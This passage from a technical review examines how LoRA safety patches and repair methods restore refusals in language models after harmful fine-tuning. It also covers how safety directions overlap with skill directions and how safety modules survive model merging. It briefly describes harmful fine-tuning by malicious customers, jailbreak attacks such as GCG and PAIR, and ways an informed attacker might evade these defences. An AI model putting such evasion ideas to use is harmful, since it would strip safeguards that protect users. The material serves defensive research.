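The leading input direction of W₀ is (1, 0), and an input of (1, 0) gives (3, 0) with or without the patch. An input of (0, 1), the weaker direction, gives (0, 1) without the patch and (0, 1.5) with it, which is 50% larger. So a patch can be at right angles to a matrix's leading direction and still change what the matrix does.

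Mou and colleagues took the eight leading input directions of the patch, V_Δ, and of the original matrix, V₀, and calculated the cosine between every pair:

$$\mathrm{Sim}=V_\Delta^\top V_0$$

A cosine of 0 means two directions are at right angles, and 1 means they are the same. Each attention and feed-forward matrix was scored by the largest of its 64 cosines. The five highest scores were typically below 0.1 for LoRA and above 0.4 for full training. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, adapters trained on 4,000 examples from finance or code overlapped more with the original directions than the safety adapter did.

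### How much overlap chance produces

A cosine below 0.1 can still be larger than chance would produce. In a 4,096-dimensional space, the squared cosines between one direction and 4,096 mutually perpendicular ones add up to 1, so their average is 1/4,096. A typical cosine is the square root of that, 1/64 or about 0.016. The largest of 64 such cosines is usually around 0.04. Llama-3.1-8B has 192 matrices that take 4,096-dimensional inputs, and the largest cosine across all of them would be about 0.06 for a random patch.

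The safety adapter is about as unrelated to the leading directions as a random patch would be, so its position doesn't show that training found a special place for safety. The cosine of 0.4 for full training is more surprising, because it is about 25 times the typical random cosine.

The contrast between LoRA and full training isn't specific to safety either. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, studied models trained on code, mathematics, instruction following or text classification. They found that LoRA often adds strong new directions nearly perpendicular to all the original ones, while full fine-tuning mostly adjusts the directions already there. The comparison with finance and code is better evidence for something special about safety, because all three patches used LoRA. But it covers only one backbone and one dataset per field, and the datasets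 may also differ in the length and style of their answers.

Eight directions are also only 0.2% of the 4,096. Even if a patch direction had a cosine of 0.1 with each of the eight, 92% of its squared length would lie in the other 4,088, which the backbone also uses. Mou and colleagues offer a proof that two transformations don't interfere if their input directions are perpendicular, but the proof requires the patch to be perpendicular to all the original directions. If the original weight matrix is square and invertible, those directions span the whole input space, so no patch can meet this condition.

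One of their checks raises a further doubt, because the overlap rose sharply when they compared more directions than the adapter's rank. A rank-8 adapter changes only eight input directions, so any extra ones should overlap no more than expected by chance. Rounding errors in the weight difference might explain the rise, because they tend to be larger where the weights are larger. If so, they may also have inflated the figure for full training.

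### What happens to ordinary prompts

Whether a patch interferes with ordinary work depends on the inputs the matrix receives. Mou and colleagues tested this more directly with 400 harmless and jailbreak instructions from AlpacaEval and SALAD-Bench. They measured how far the patch moved the model's internal state at each prompt's last token, layer by layer. LoRA moved the state less than full training did on harmless prompts, and more on jailbreaks.

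The smaller shift on harmless prompts is better evidence than the cosines. The adapters changed most layers' weights more than full training did, so the smaller shift means that the model hardly used the changed directions on those prompts. However, the harmless prompts were general instructions, so the test provides little evidence about harmless questions that sound dangerous.

Zhang, He and colleagues, who repaired models with one refusal example, provide a different kind of evidence. They found that the 20 strongest directions held 86% of the squared size of a safety gradient in Llama-2-7B-Chat, and 92 to 95% in three newer models. Changing the weights along those 20 directions was enough to restore refusals after harmful fine-tuning. Some of this concentration is unavoidable, because one example's gradient for a weight matrix can't have more directions than the example has tokens. More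 importantly, the concentration doesn't show that safety has its own directions, because the 20 that control refusals could also matter for mathematics.

### Keeping or removing the alignment directions

Ponkshe and colleagues tested separation in four experiments on Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5 models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Like SafeLoRA, they started from the alignment change, the aligned model's weights minus the base model's. They took its k leading output directions as the columns of a matrix U_k. They could then keep only the part of a fine-tuning update Δ that lay in those directions, or remove that part:

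$$\Delta_{\text{keep}}=U_kU_k^\top\Delta,\qquad \Delta_{\text{remove}}=(I-U_kU_k^\top)\Delta$$

Any projection shrinks an update, and this alone weakens its effects, so the researchers repeated each test with two controls. One used k randomly chosen singular vectors of the alignment change, and the other used the leading singular vectors of a random matrix. Both controls kept about as much of the update's squared size as the alignment directions did.

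For the first experiment, they fine-tuned each aligned model separately on 20,000 mathematics problems and on 4,000 harmful examples from BeaverTails. The table shows the results of keeping only a quarter of the directions. Each cell gives accuracy on GSM8K after mathematics training, followed by harmfulness on AdvBench after harmful training, which GPT-4o-mini scored from 1 to 5.

| Model | Aligned | Full update | Alignment directions | Random matrix |
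|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 13% / 2.80 | 36% / 4.07 | 21% / 3.29 | 17% / 3.05 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 47% / 1.55 | 61% / 2.09 | 53% / 1.80 | 50% / 1.65 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 61% / 1.47 | 72% / 2.16 | 64% / 1.71 | 63% / 1.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74% / 1.30 | 81% / 2.12 | 74% / 1.56 | 75% / 1.40 |
| Llama-2-7B | 20% / 1.74 | 30% / 3.41 | 24% / 2.34 | 23% / 1.91 |

Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the alignment directions strengthen both useful and harmful training, so they reflect general learning rather than safety. The results from the two smallest models fit this conclusion well. In the larger models, the alignment directions made a clear difference to harm but hardly any to mathematics. In Llama-2-7B, they preserved 36% of the increase in harmfulness, compared with 10% for the random directions, and 40% of the gain in mathematics, compared with 30% for the random directions.

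If harmful training partly reverses the alignment, we would expect this imbalance. The evidence is weak, since one percentage point on GSM8K is about 13 problems and harmfulness may not rise in proportion to the weight change. Still, the results don't show that the two kinds of training use the alignment directions equally. They also count against SafeLoRA's assumption that changes in the alignment directions are safe, because in every model those changes produced more harm than changes in random directions.

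The alignment change also reflects helpfulness training, so Ponkshe and colleagues made a second set of candidate directions by training two Llama base models only on the safe answers in BeaverTails. The results were similar, but this training had made the models only slightly safer. Llama-2-7B's harm score fell from 4.27 to 3.54, whereas the vendor's aligned version scored 1.74. The resulting directions may therefore contain little of what makes an aligned model refuse.

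### Filtering a mixed update

The second experiment is closer to the situation of a company that offers fine-tuning. Ponkshe and colleagues mixed 20% harmful examples into the mathematics data, trained each model on the mixture, and removed the leading alignment directions from the update. As they removed more directions, both harmfulness and accuracy in mathematics fell. Removing alignment directions reduced accuracy more than removing random ones did, with no clear additional gain in safety.

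Their tables also give results for the opposite operation, keeping only part of the update. With half of the alignment directions, Llama-2-7B kept half of its gain in mathematics and 31% of the increase in harmfulness. A random matrix gave the same scores. Shrinking the update therefore reduced the added harmfulness somewhat more than the gain in mathematics in this model, but choosing the alignment directions over random ones didn't help.

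Over-refusal doesn't explain the lower harm scores. In tests on the 1.5B and 3B Qwen models, refusals of harmless XSTest prompts stayed between 3 and 6% under all the projections. Accuracy on MMLU was also stable, at 61 to 62% for the smaller model and 64 to 65% for the larger one. The projections reduced the models' new skill in mathematics, but not their general knowledge.

This makes filters based on alignment directions look unpromising, but it doesn't rule out every selective repair. SafeLoRA made one Llama-2 model much safer by correcting only a few of its matrices. Ponkshe and colleagues projected the same share of directions in every matrix, and tested single layers in only one model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. Selecting which matrices to correct may still work, even if selecting directions within them doesn't.

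### Comparing updates and activations

In the third experiment, Ponkshe and colleagues looked for a safety subspace anywhere in the weights. They took enough leading directions of each update to cover a chosen share of its squared size, and measured how much two such sets overlapped:

$$\mathrm{MSO}=\frac{\lVert Q_1^\top Q_2\rVert_F^2}{\min(k_1,k_2)},\qquad \text{chance level}=\frac{\max(k_1,k_2)}{d}$$

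Q₁ and Q₂ hold the two sets of directions as columns, k₁ and k₂ are the number of directions in each set, and d is the width of the space. The score is 1 if one set lies within the other and 0 if they are perpendicular. The score expected by chance depends heavily on the size of the sets. Two random sets of eight directions in 4,096 dimensions score 0.002 on average, and two random sets of 1,024 score 0.25. If every cosine in Mou and colleagues' comparison were below 0.1, the score on this scale would be below 0.08.

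The harmful update overlapped most with the mathematics update, in every model and layer. If safety had its own subspace, the harmful update should have overlapped most with the alignment change, because both would alter that subspace, in opposite directions. The harmful and mathematics updates both overlapped with the alignment change more than chance would predict.

The comparison is somewhat uneven because the harmful and mathematics updates started from the same aligned model and used the same training settings, while the vendors had aligned the models with different methods and far more data. The shared training conditions could explain some of the extra overlap. Ponkshe and colleagues partly addressed this by repeating the tests on a Llama-3.2-1B model that they had aligned themselves with DPO, and the results held.

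The fourth experiment compared the models' activations on 5,000 prompts from each of three datasets, one mathematical and two harmful. The activations for the two harmful datasets didn't always overlap more with each other than with the mathematics activations.

This shows that harmful prompts don't use a region of their own, but a model could still separate them from harmless ones. Suppose the activations for harmless prompts scatter around (3, 1) and those for harmful prompts around (3, −1). Both groups spread over the same plane, so their overlap score is 1, yet the sign of the second number separates them. Ponkshe and colleagues accept that adding or removing a single direction in the activations can control refusals in a given model. They object to the stronger claim that such directions serve only safety and stay the same after further training.

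### When perpendicular directions do damage

Perpendicular changes can also do harm. Shuttleworth and colleagues call the strong new directions that LoRA adds "intruder dimensions". When they weakened these directions after training, the models recovered much of their ability to predict ordinary text and lost little of the new skill.

The damage depends on the patch's strength. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, derive a critical merging coefficient for each matrix:

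$$s^*=\frac{\bar\theta}{\gamma\,\sigma_1(BA)}$$

The critical strength θ̄ depends only on the singular values of the original matrix. The denominator contains the adapter's scaling factor γ, equal to α/r, and its largest singular value. If s* is 0.5, an intruder should appear once the merging coefficient exceeds 0.5. Across 18 adapters, the prediction was within a factor of two for 82% of the matrices.

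The table shows how perplexity on WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles, rises with the merging coefficient. Lower is better.

| Adapter | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics, rank 256 | 6.3 | 7.2 | 13.7 | 15,562 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instructions, rank 16 | 6.6 | 6.7 | 6.8 | 7.8 |

On average, half the matrices had passed their thresholds at a coefficient of 1.74 for the Llama adapter and 3.80 for the Qwen adapter. In a test on Mistral-7B, changing only the matrices predicted to be past the threshold raised perplexity from 4.9 to 9,340, while an equally large change to the other matrices raised it to 39.

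Full fine-tuning avoided intruders because it spread its change over about 385 directions in Qwen2.5-7B and 345 in Llama-3.1-8B, so no single direction came near the threshold. Mou and colleagues' adapters, trained at a twentieth of Xie and Alanwar's learning rate, may have been harmless because they were weak enough rather than because they were perpendicular. Mistral's results also fit this explanation. It lost the most MMLU points among Mou and colleagues' 7B and 8B models, and it was the most fragile model in Xie and Alanwar's main tests. With a rank-256 adapter at normal strength, 91% of Mistral's matrices contained intruders. But Xie and Alanwar trained no safety adapters, so nobody has tested this explanation on a refusal patch.

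### Do different datasets find the same safety parameters?

If a safety region exists, different sets of harmful prompts should lead to the same one. In *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) tested this for published methods that look for important weights, neurons, layers or adapter entries. They ran each method on ten datasets and divided the number of parameters it found on all ten by the number it found on at least one.

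| Method | What it selects | Overlap | After removing parameters also important for utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNIP | Single weights | 0.28–0.46 | 0.15–0.26 |
| Wanda | Single weights | 0.55–0.72 | 0.25–0.37 |
| SafeNeuron | Neurons | 0.48–0.62 | 0.14–0.19 |
| NLSR, on Llama-3-8B | LoRA entries | 0.39 | 0.08 |

Each of the first three rows covers four aligned models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. NLSR did far worse on Mistral-7B-v0.2, with an overlap of 0.01. Li, Su and colleagues couldn't reproduce the published result for whole layers.

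They describe the overlap as low to moderate, but their measure is very strict, because every dataset that adds a few stray parameters enlarges the denominator. With ten equally large regions, an overlap of 0.29 could mean that each region shares as much as 80% of its parameters with all the others, or as little as 31%. Random regions of 1% of the weights would share almost nothing, so the methods do find a common core. The sharp drop in the last column suggests that much of this core also serves ordinary tasks. This supports Ponkshe and colleagues' view that safety and utility share parameters, but not the idea that safety has no consistent location.

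### Directions can change during training

A measurement taken before fine-tuning may also be a poor predictor of what happens later. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same high-dimensional arithmetic as above. If d of a model's n directions affect safety, a random update has only about d/n of its squared length in them. With billions of parameters and few safety directions, fine-tuning on harmless data should then almost never damage refusals, but in practice it often does.

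Their explanation is that training follows a curve. An update can start at right angles to the safety directions and bend towards them as the gradient changes. Under their assumptions, early movement into those directions grows at least with the square of training time t, and the damage grows with the square of the movement:

$$\text{movement}\gtrsim\frac{\gamma}{2}t^2,\qquad\text{damage}\gtrsim\lambda\gamma^2t^4$$

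γ in these formulas measures how strongly the path bends towards the safety directions, and λ measures how sensitive safety is to movement along them. Doubling the training time would multiply this lower bound on the damage by 16. A filter that checks only the starting direction would miss the problem.

The evidence for the mechanism is incomplete. Springer and colleagues didn't measure the bending, which takes too much computation, but they estimated how far finished updates moved into sensitive directions in Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. After full fine-tuning, this score separated most of the dangerous datasets from the safe ones, but it showed no clear pattern for LoRA. They also found that safety depended strongly on only a few directions. However, they estimated this from the gradients of 100 safe answers, which can't reveal more than 100 directions.

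Guo and colleagues found a different geometry, in which alignment makes safety less sensitive to weight changes and harmless fine-tuning then concentrates the sensitivity in the late feed-forward blocks. In both accounts, the sensitive directions can shift during training, which is a problem for any method that chooses them in advance.

### How far the two findings are compatible

Mou and colleagues trained a small, separate patch on refusals, whereas Ponkshe and colleagues tried to separate two things that a single training run had mixed. The patch can work even if that separation is impossible, because a patch trained only on refusals contains no new skill to preserve. To measure utility, Mou and colleagues tested abilities that the backbone already had, while Ponkshe and colleagues mainly tested the mathematics that the model had just learned. Where Ponkshe and colleagues did test existing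 knowledge, the model retained it after every projection.

The two papers also disagree little about full training. Mou and colleagues found high overlap with it, and Ponkshe and colleagues used it throughout. The low overlap comes only from LoRA, which Ponkshe and colleagues didn't test.

The conflict is over why the patches do little harm to general ability. Mou and colleagues say it is because safety occupies nearly separate directions, but their cosines are close to what chance would produce. A simpler explanation that fits both sets of results is that the patches are weak and low-rank, and respond to features that are common in jailbreaks and rare in ordinary prompts.

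To test whether safety has its own directions in the weights, researchers could train LoRA patches for safety, finance and code on the same backbone, create a random patch with the same singular values as the safety patch, and raise each patch's merging coefficient until general ability fell. If safety had its own directions, the safety patch's coefficient should go much higher than the random patch's before that happened.

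## Training a patch on models already damaged

A company that sells fine-tuning as a service trains its own model on each customer's data and lets the customer use the result online. Customers choose the data, and often the learning rate and the number of passes over the data. Some customers train on dialogue summaries and others on harmful answers, and the company may not know which customers are doing which. It would like to make one safety patch in advance and add it to every customer's model.

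A RESTA vector doesn't suit this job well, because each model has lost a different amount of safety. Suppose one customer's training did damage of κ = 0.2, in RESTA's notation, and another's did κ = 3. A merging coefficient of 1 overshoots by 0.8 on the first model and leaves damage of 2 on the second. The best compromise, a coefficient of 1.6, is still off by 1.4 on both models.

Li and colleagues try to improve the patch instead of the coefficient. Their method, TRACE, trains the patch while gradually damaging the model underneath it, so the patch has to work at many levels of damage.

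### How TRACE works

The company needs harmful questions with harmful answers, the same questions with refusals, and ordinary questions with good answers. It starts from its aligned model and an empty LoRA adapter, then repeats two steps:

1. With the adapter switched off, train all the backbone's weights on a batch of harmful answers and a batch of ordinary ones.
2. With the adapter switched on and the backbone frozen, train the adapter on a batch of refusals and a batch of ordinary answers.

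If θ is the backbone, φ the adapter and η a learning rate, step t is

$$\theta_t=\theta_{t-1}-\eta_\theta\nabla_\theta\left[\ell_{\text{harm}}(\theta_{t-1})+\ell_{\text{task}}(\theta_{t-1})\right]$$

$$\phi_t=\phi_{t-1}-\eta_\phi\nabla_\phi\left[\ell_{\text{refuse}}(\theta_t+\phi_{t-1})+\ell_{\text{task}}(\theta_t+\phi_{t-1})\right]$$

After training, the company discards the damaged backbone, keeps the adapter, and adds it to every customer's model with a coefficient of 1.

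Li and colleagues trained the patch on 5,000 harmful questions from BeaverTails, each paired with the same one-sentence refusal, and 5,000 general instructions from WizardLM. They made ten passes over the data and gave the adapter a rank of 64. Training took about 21 minutes for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on a machine with eight H800 graphics processors. Adding the patch to a customer's model took 0.4 seconds, compared with 6.7 seconds for RESTA and 430 seconds for EnchTable.

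### Customers with purely harmful data

Li and colleagues imitated malicious customers by fully fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3.5-9B for five passes on 100, 500 or 1,000 harmful examples. The table shows the safety rate on StrongREJECT, in per cent. Llama Guard judged the Llama models, and Qwen3Guard judged the Qwen models.

| Method | Llama, 100 | Llama, 500 | Llama, 1,000 | Qwen, 100 | Qwen, 500 | Qwen, 1,000 |
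|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 18 | 10 | 11 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| RESTA | 99 | 15 | 8 | 10 | 3 | 3 |
| EnchTable | 100 | 16 | 10 | 10 | 21 | 4 |
| SafeLoRA | 18 | 8 | 23 | 4 | 53 | 38 |
| Safe Delta | 18 | 12 | 15 | 44 | 15 | 21 |
| One-example repair | 100 | 67 | 13 | 36 | 53 | 2 |
| TRACE | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Among the three Llama models, RESTA restored safety only in the one trained on the smallest dataset, and EnchTable did little better. All three had similarly low safety rates before the repair, so you can't tell from that rate how hard a model will be to repair.

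RESTA may have failed because of the kind of data rather than the number of examples. The 100 examples came from ShadowAlignment, the 500 from PureBad and the 1,000 from SafeRLHF, so both changed together. SafeLoRA did better on the larger Qwen sets than on the smallest. To separate the two causes, researchers would have to draw all three sizes from one dataset.

The one-example repair also did much worse here than in its original tests, which included models damaged by 1,000 harmful examples. The two teams used different harmful data and different test questions, so how well the method works may depend on the kind of damage.

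In another experiment, Li and colleagues kept each dataset fixed and raised the number of training passes from 5 to 30. TRACE's lowest safety rate was 98.7%. On the Qwen model trained on 100 examples, longer training lowered the one-example repair's safety rate from 36% to 23% but raised Safe Delta's from 44% to 83%.

### Customers with mixed data

Next, they mixed PureBad's harmful examples into three ordinary datasets: dialogue summaries, database queries and GSM8K's maths problems. Each cell shows the safety rate, then the task score, both as percentages.

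| Method | Llama, dialogues | Llama, queries | Llama, maths | Qwen, dialogues | Qwen, queries | Qwen, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 11 / 47 | 20 / 76 | 12 / 40 | 2 / 50 | 4 / 77 | 1 / 59 |
| RESTA | 13 / 48 | 21 / 76 | 21 / 43 | 30 / 49 | 4 / 78 | 50 / 63 |
| SafeLoRA | 83 / 8 | 93 / 49 | 92 / 33 | 86 / 50 | 68 / 90 | 99 / 67 |
| Safe Delta | 98 / 37 | 98 / 69 | 98 / 2 | 100 / 44 | 100 / 61 | 100 / 78 |
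| TRACE | 100 / 47 | 98 / 77 | 100 / 40 | 98 / 50 | 94 / 78 | 100 / 57 |

SafeLoRA and Safe Delta, which both correct the fine-tuning change itself, restored far more safety here than on most of the purely harmful sets. Li and colleagues suggest that the ordinary examples enlarge the total weight change, so Safe Delta suppresses more of it. This would also explain why Safe Delta improved with longer training. On Llama, though, the stronger correction damaged performance on the customer's task, with Safe Delta cutting the maths score from 40% to 2%.

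TRACE kept every task score within 1.7 points of the unrepaired model's, and within 0.5 points when the customer's data was entirely harmless. But a repair can sometimes raise the task score. On the Qwen maths model, Safe Delta matched TRACE's safety rate and scored 78% on the task, compared with 57% for TRACE. Fine-tuning may have made the model worse at maths, in which case undoing part of it would improve the score.

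Li and colleagues also tested whether the patch or the merging rule limited RESTA's performance. The main obstacle was the patch, a conventional vector. At the large coefficient mentioned earlier, RESTA with its own vector had a safety rate of 74.4% on a harmful customer's model but a task score of only 6.3% on a harmless customer's. With the TRACE adapter in place of the vector and a newly chosen coefficient, the figures rose to 97.8% and 46.3%. The TRACE adapter added unchanged gave 99.7% and 50.4%.

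### Training along a path of damage

The next table shows what happened when Li and colleagues left out parts of TRACE. The safety rates are for a damaged Llama model, apparently the one trained on 500 harmful examples. The MMLU scores show the patch's effect on general knowledge.

| Version | Safety rate | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | 9.58% | 68.30% |
| Patch trained on the undamaged model | 15.97% | 65.93% |
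| Patch trained only on the final damaged model | 9.00% | 66.35% |
| No ordinary data in the damage step | 2.88% | 24.73% |
| No ordinary data in the repair step | 5.11% | 24.73% |
| TRACE | 100.00% | 67.97% |

Training the patch on a single state of the model failed, whether the model was intact or badly damaged. Li and colleagues think such a patch fits that state too closely. Both steps also needed ordinary data; without it, the patched model just repeated the same tokens.

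Those broken models also raise doubts about the safety rate. Repeated tokens can hardly help anyone cause harm, yet Llama Guard rated at least 95% of these models' answers unsafe. In a separate check, GPT-5.6 Luna classified 58% of one unrepaired model's responses to harmful requests as refusals. That model was trained on the 500 examples, and neither of the two unrepaired models trained this way had a safety rate above 10%. The automatic judges may have rated many useless or evasive answers as unsafe.

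This could favour TRACE, which teaches the model one plain refusal that any judge would recognise. The rival methods may have worked better than their safety rates suggest. TRACE's result is more reliable, because GPT-5.6 Luna also classified 94 to 100% of the patched models' responses as refusals.

### Customers with harmless data

A patch trained on just one damaged model can still work if customers do only mild damage. Wang, Kou and colleagues (2026), in *SafeGene*, train a LoRA adapter to restore refusals in a lightly damaged copy of the aligned model. They drop the adapter from some layers and multiply it by a separate coefficient in each remaining layer ℓ:

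$$\Delta W^{(\ell)}=\alpha_\ell\,B^{(\ell)}A^{(\ell)}$$

For each customer's model, they tune only these coefficients, using a few examples.

The experiments used five models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, fine-tuned on 9,000 harmless examples from one of four tasks, such as sorting news stories. On average, fine-tuning raised the attack success rate from 32.2% to 39.9%, and the patch lowered it to 28.4%. Task accuracy stayed at 90.1%. On Qwen2.5-7B, tuning the coefficients instead of leaving them all at 1 lowered attack success on BeaverTails by only 1.0 to 1.6 points. A fixed coefficient can evidently be good enough when the damage is mild and similar from one customer to the next.

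These rates also depend heavily on the judge. For Qwen2.5-7B, the patch reduced the attack success rate from 43% to 32% according to the main judge, and from 3.3% to 0.5% according to a second judge, Qwen3.5-Flash, which scored a sample of the same benchmarks.

Real customers vary more than a research team's own fine-tuned models. Han and Takahashi tested one patch on public models that other people had trained, with methods and data of many kinds. Their patch needs no training. They average the aligned model's activations on harmful prompts, subtract the average on harmless ones, and scale the difference to a direction v of length 1. The patch is

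$$\Delta W=\lambda\,v\,v^\top W$$

With λ = 0.2, whatever the matrix W outputs along v becomes 20% larger, and the rest of its output stays the same.

On eight models derived from Llama-3.2-1B, the patch raised the average safety score by 8.5 points, more than RESTA did, but lowered acceptance of harmless prompts by 2.1 points. Three of the eight models got worse on an average of safety, resistance to misuse in cyberattacks, acceptance of harmless prompts and general ability. On four models derived from Qwen3.5-27B, the patch raised safety by 5.6 points but lowered acceptance by 7.6 and general ability by 2.5. On two models where the patch had lowered acceptance by more than 4 points, rebuilding it with ordinary Alpaca instructions as the harmless prompts turned the losses into gains of 1.2 and 4.5 points.

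Li and colleagues didn't test TRACE for over-refusal, and they leave ambiguous requests to future work. The risk of over-refusal is probably greatest for harmless customers, whose models have lost little safety but receive a patch strong enough to restore refusals in a badly damaged model. As with the one-example repair, the utility tests would detect little of this over-refusal.

### Absorbing harmful updates during training

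A company that runs the training can also limit the damage while it happens. The Buffer-and-Reinforce method of Ham and colleagues uses the two adapters described earlier, one that removes refusals, called the buffer, and one that restores them. The company first attaches the buffer to the aligned model and freezes both. It trains a third adapter on the customer's data, then removes the buffer and merges the customer's adapter with the one that restores refusals.

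Making the model unsafe helps because ordinary training slows down as an answer becomes likely, as explained under gradient ascent. If the aligned model gives a harmful token a probability of 1%, the gradient on the token's raw score has a magnitude of 0.99. If the buffer raises that probability to 95%, the magnitude falls to 0.05. The customer's adapter therefore learns little from the harmful examples, and removing the buffer also removes the harmful behaviour.

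An earlier method, Security Vector, used the same idea. Ham and colleagues tested the explanation by measuring gradients in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. With the buffer attached, the gradients in the first 16 layers had almost no component that would reduce safety. In the later layers, the gradients for mathematics problems were about as large as before. This evidence is somewhat selective, because they looked at the safety effect in the layers where it was clearest and at mathematics in different layers.

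### Merging with the customer's adapter

The refusal adapter may change the same outputs as the customer's adapter. To reduce this overlap, the method applies QR decomposition to B_U, the output matrix of the customer's adapter W_U = B_U A_U. This gives a matrix Q, whose columns are perpendicular directions covering every output that the customer's adapter can change. If W_R is the refusal adapter's weight change, the final weights are

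$$\tilde W_R=(I-\alpha QQ^\top)W_R,\qquad W_{\text{final}}=W+\tfrac12\left(W_U+\tilde W_R\right)$$

Suppose the customer's adapter changes two outputs by (4, 0) and the refusal adapter changes them by (2, 3). The overlap is the 2 in the first output. Ham and colleagues use α = 0.1, which removes a tenth of the overlap and reduces the refusal adapter's change to (1.8, 3). Averaging the two adapters' changes then gives (2.9, 1.5).

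In the main test, the customer's data consisted of 1,000 examples, 90% from GSM8K and 10% harmful. The table shows the harmful score (the percentage of answers on BeaverTails that were harmful) and the percentage accuracy on GSM8K for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

| Model | Harmful score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 19.2 | 62.8 |
| Ordinary LoRA training | 75.2 | 68.4 |
| Buffer only | 18.0 | 75.4 |
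| Refusal adapter only | 9.6 | 67.3 |
| Refusal adapter with QR-based merging, no buffer | 21.8 | 56.6 |
| Buffer and refusal adapter, without QR-based merging | 4.7 | 74.0 |
| Full method | 8.4 | 77.5 |

The buffer alone prevented nearly all the damage and improved accuracy. The refusal adapter also worked without the buffer, repairing a model after its training was finished, which is the situation TRACE addresses. QR-based merging performed poorly without the buffer because the customer's adapter then contained harmful changes, and the merging preserved them along with the mathematical ability.

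The full method's harmful score stayed between 8.1 and 8.8 whether none or all of the customer's data was harmful, while the score with ordinary training rose from 33 to 81. In the same main test, the full method's harmful score was 3.0 on Gemma-2-9B and 5.5 on Qwen3-4B, again with little or no loss of accuracy compared with ordinary training.

Whether removing the overlap preserves accuracy is less clear. The adapters have a rank of 32, so in a matrix with 4,096 outputs, a random patch would have only 0.8% of its squared length in the customer's directions. Removing a tenth of that should change almost nothing. Yet raising α from 0 to 0.1 raised accuracy from 74.0% to 77.5%, and raising it further to 1 brought no more gain. Ham and colleagues describe the version with α = 0 as adding the refusal adapter directly. If that version also skipped the averaging, which weakens the patch, then averaging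 might explain the improvement better than the projection does. Testing averaging without projection would settle this.

### Two comparisons with SafeLoRA

As a baseline in the main test, SafeLoRA had a harmful score of 26.0 and an accuracy of 72.8%, compared with 8.4 and 77.5% for Buffer-and-Reinforce. Ham and colleagues also report a second comparison, in which SafeLoRA had a harmful score of 18.0 and an accuracy of 63.3%.

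In the second comparison, they applied SafeLoRA's kind of projection to their own adapters, keeping only the part of the customer's adapter that lay in the refusal adapter's directions. This preserved about 0.001% of the customer's adapter, measured by squared size along its original direction. The result was nearly identical to the original model, which had a harmful score of 19.2 and an accuracy of 62.8%. A refusal adapter is therefore a poor filter for a customer's training. The first comparison is fairer because SafeLoRA normally filters with the whole alignment change, which includes helpfulness training.

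### Attacks designed against the patch

Ham and colleagues tested their method against three existing jailbreak methods. Against GCG, which adds an optimised string of characters to the prompt, the harmful score was 3.1, compared with 74.7 after ordinary training. Scores remained higher against PAIR (27.0, compared with 68.4) and a similar method, TAP (20.0, compared with 53.0). Li and colleagues didn't test TRACE against jailbreaks.

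Neither team tested its defence against a customer who knows about it and designs training data to defeat it. Such a customer might try to get past the buffer with harmful answers in a language or code that the buffer hasn't learned, since these would still produce large gradients. Against TRACE, a customer could submit many training jobs and look for a model that stays harmful after patching. Li and colleagues consider this too expensive to be practical, and assume customers can't see the patch or the weights. With an open model, an attacker could build a copy of the patch and train against it, but it would be easier to run the model without the patch.

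Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, did test a repair against an attacker who knew how it worked. Their repair is a different one, which removes the two strongest directions of the fine-tuning change. The repair restored refusals on four models, but on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct it weakened after longer ordinary training and failed completely once the attacker spread the change over more directions. They recommend testing any such defence against an informed attacker first.

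## Combining a safety module with other merged modules

Some developers build one model by merging several separately trained modules, for example for mathematics, code, medicine and safety. A safety module works less well in such a merge than as the only addition to a backbone, because averaging weakens every module and the skill modules may push the same weights in the opposite direction.

### One safety vector and three skill vectors

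Suppose four modules change three weights of a backbone as follows. The last three rows show the results of three merging rules.

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Mathematics | −0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Code | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Medicine | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| Sum | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Average | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| TIES, without trimming | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

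In weight 2, the code and medicine changes cancel, so averaging divides the safety change by four. This is dilution, and with ten modules only a tenth of the safety change would remain. In weight 1, dilution alone would leave 0.2, but the mathematics and code vectors have the opposite sign and reduce it to 0.1.

Adding the vectors at full strength avoids dilution, but the change in weight 3 is now 1.2, twice as large as in any single module, which could damage the backbone. A developer can also give the safety vector a coefficient of 1 and the others 0.25. The safety changes are then almost intact, at 0.7 and 0.4, but the skills stay weak and any side effects of the safety vector return at full strength.

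TIES does well here because the safety vector is large. If the mathematics vector were three times as long, its change to weight 1 would be −1.2. The negative changes would then add up to more than the positive ones, and TIES would change the weight by −0.7, in the opposite direction to the safety vector.

Averaging weakens safety more when the backbone is a base model that gets all of its alignment from one of the merged vectors, because it then dilutes all of the model's refusal behavior. If the backbone is already aligned, averaging dilutes only the extra safety from the patch.

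### How much safety survives

The simplest case has no skill modules. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) averaged the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-2.5-7B with their own base models. As the base model's share rose, safety scores on ToxiGen, a test of toxic text, fell to about the base models' level. The paper argues that such a merge adds no new risk, because anyone can already download the base model. But users who expect the merged model to behave like the instruction-tuned one could still get a less safe model than they expect.

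In *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) compared merging with the usual approach of training one model on mixed data. They started from a version of Aya 23 8B that its developers had not optimised for safety. They trained one copy on safety data, one on general instructions, and one on a mixture with 15% safety data, then merged the first two. The table shows how much each model reduced harmful answers compared with the starting model, then how often GPT-4 preferred its answers on ordinary prompts. Both are percentages, averaged over six languages.

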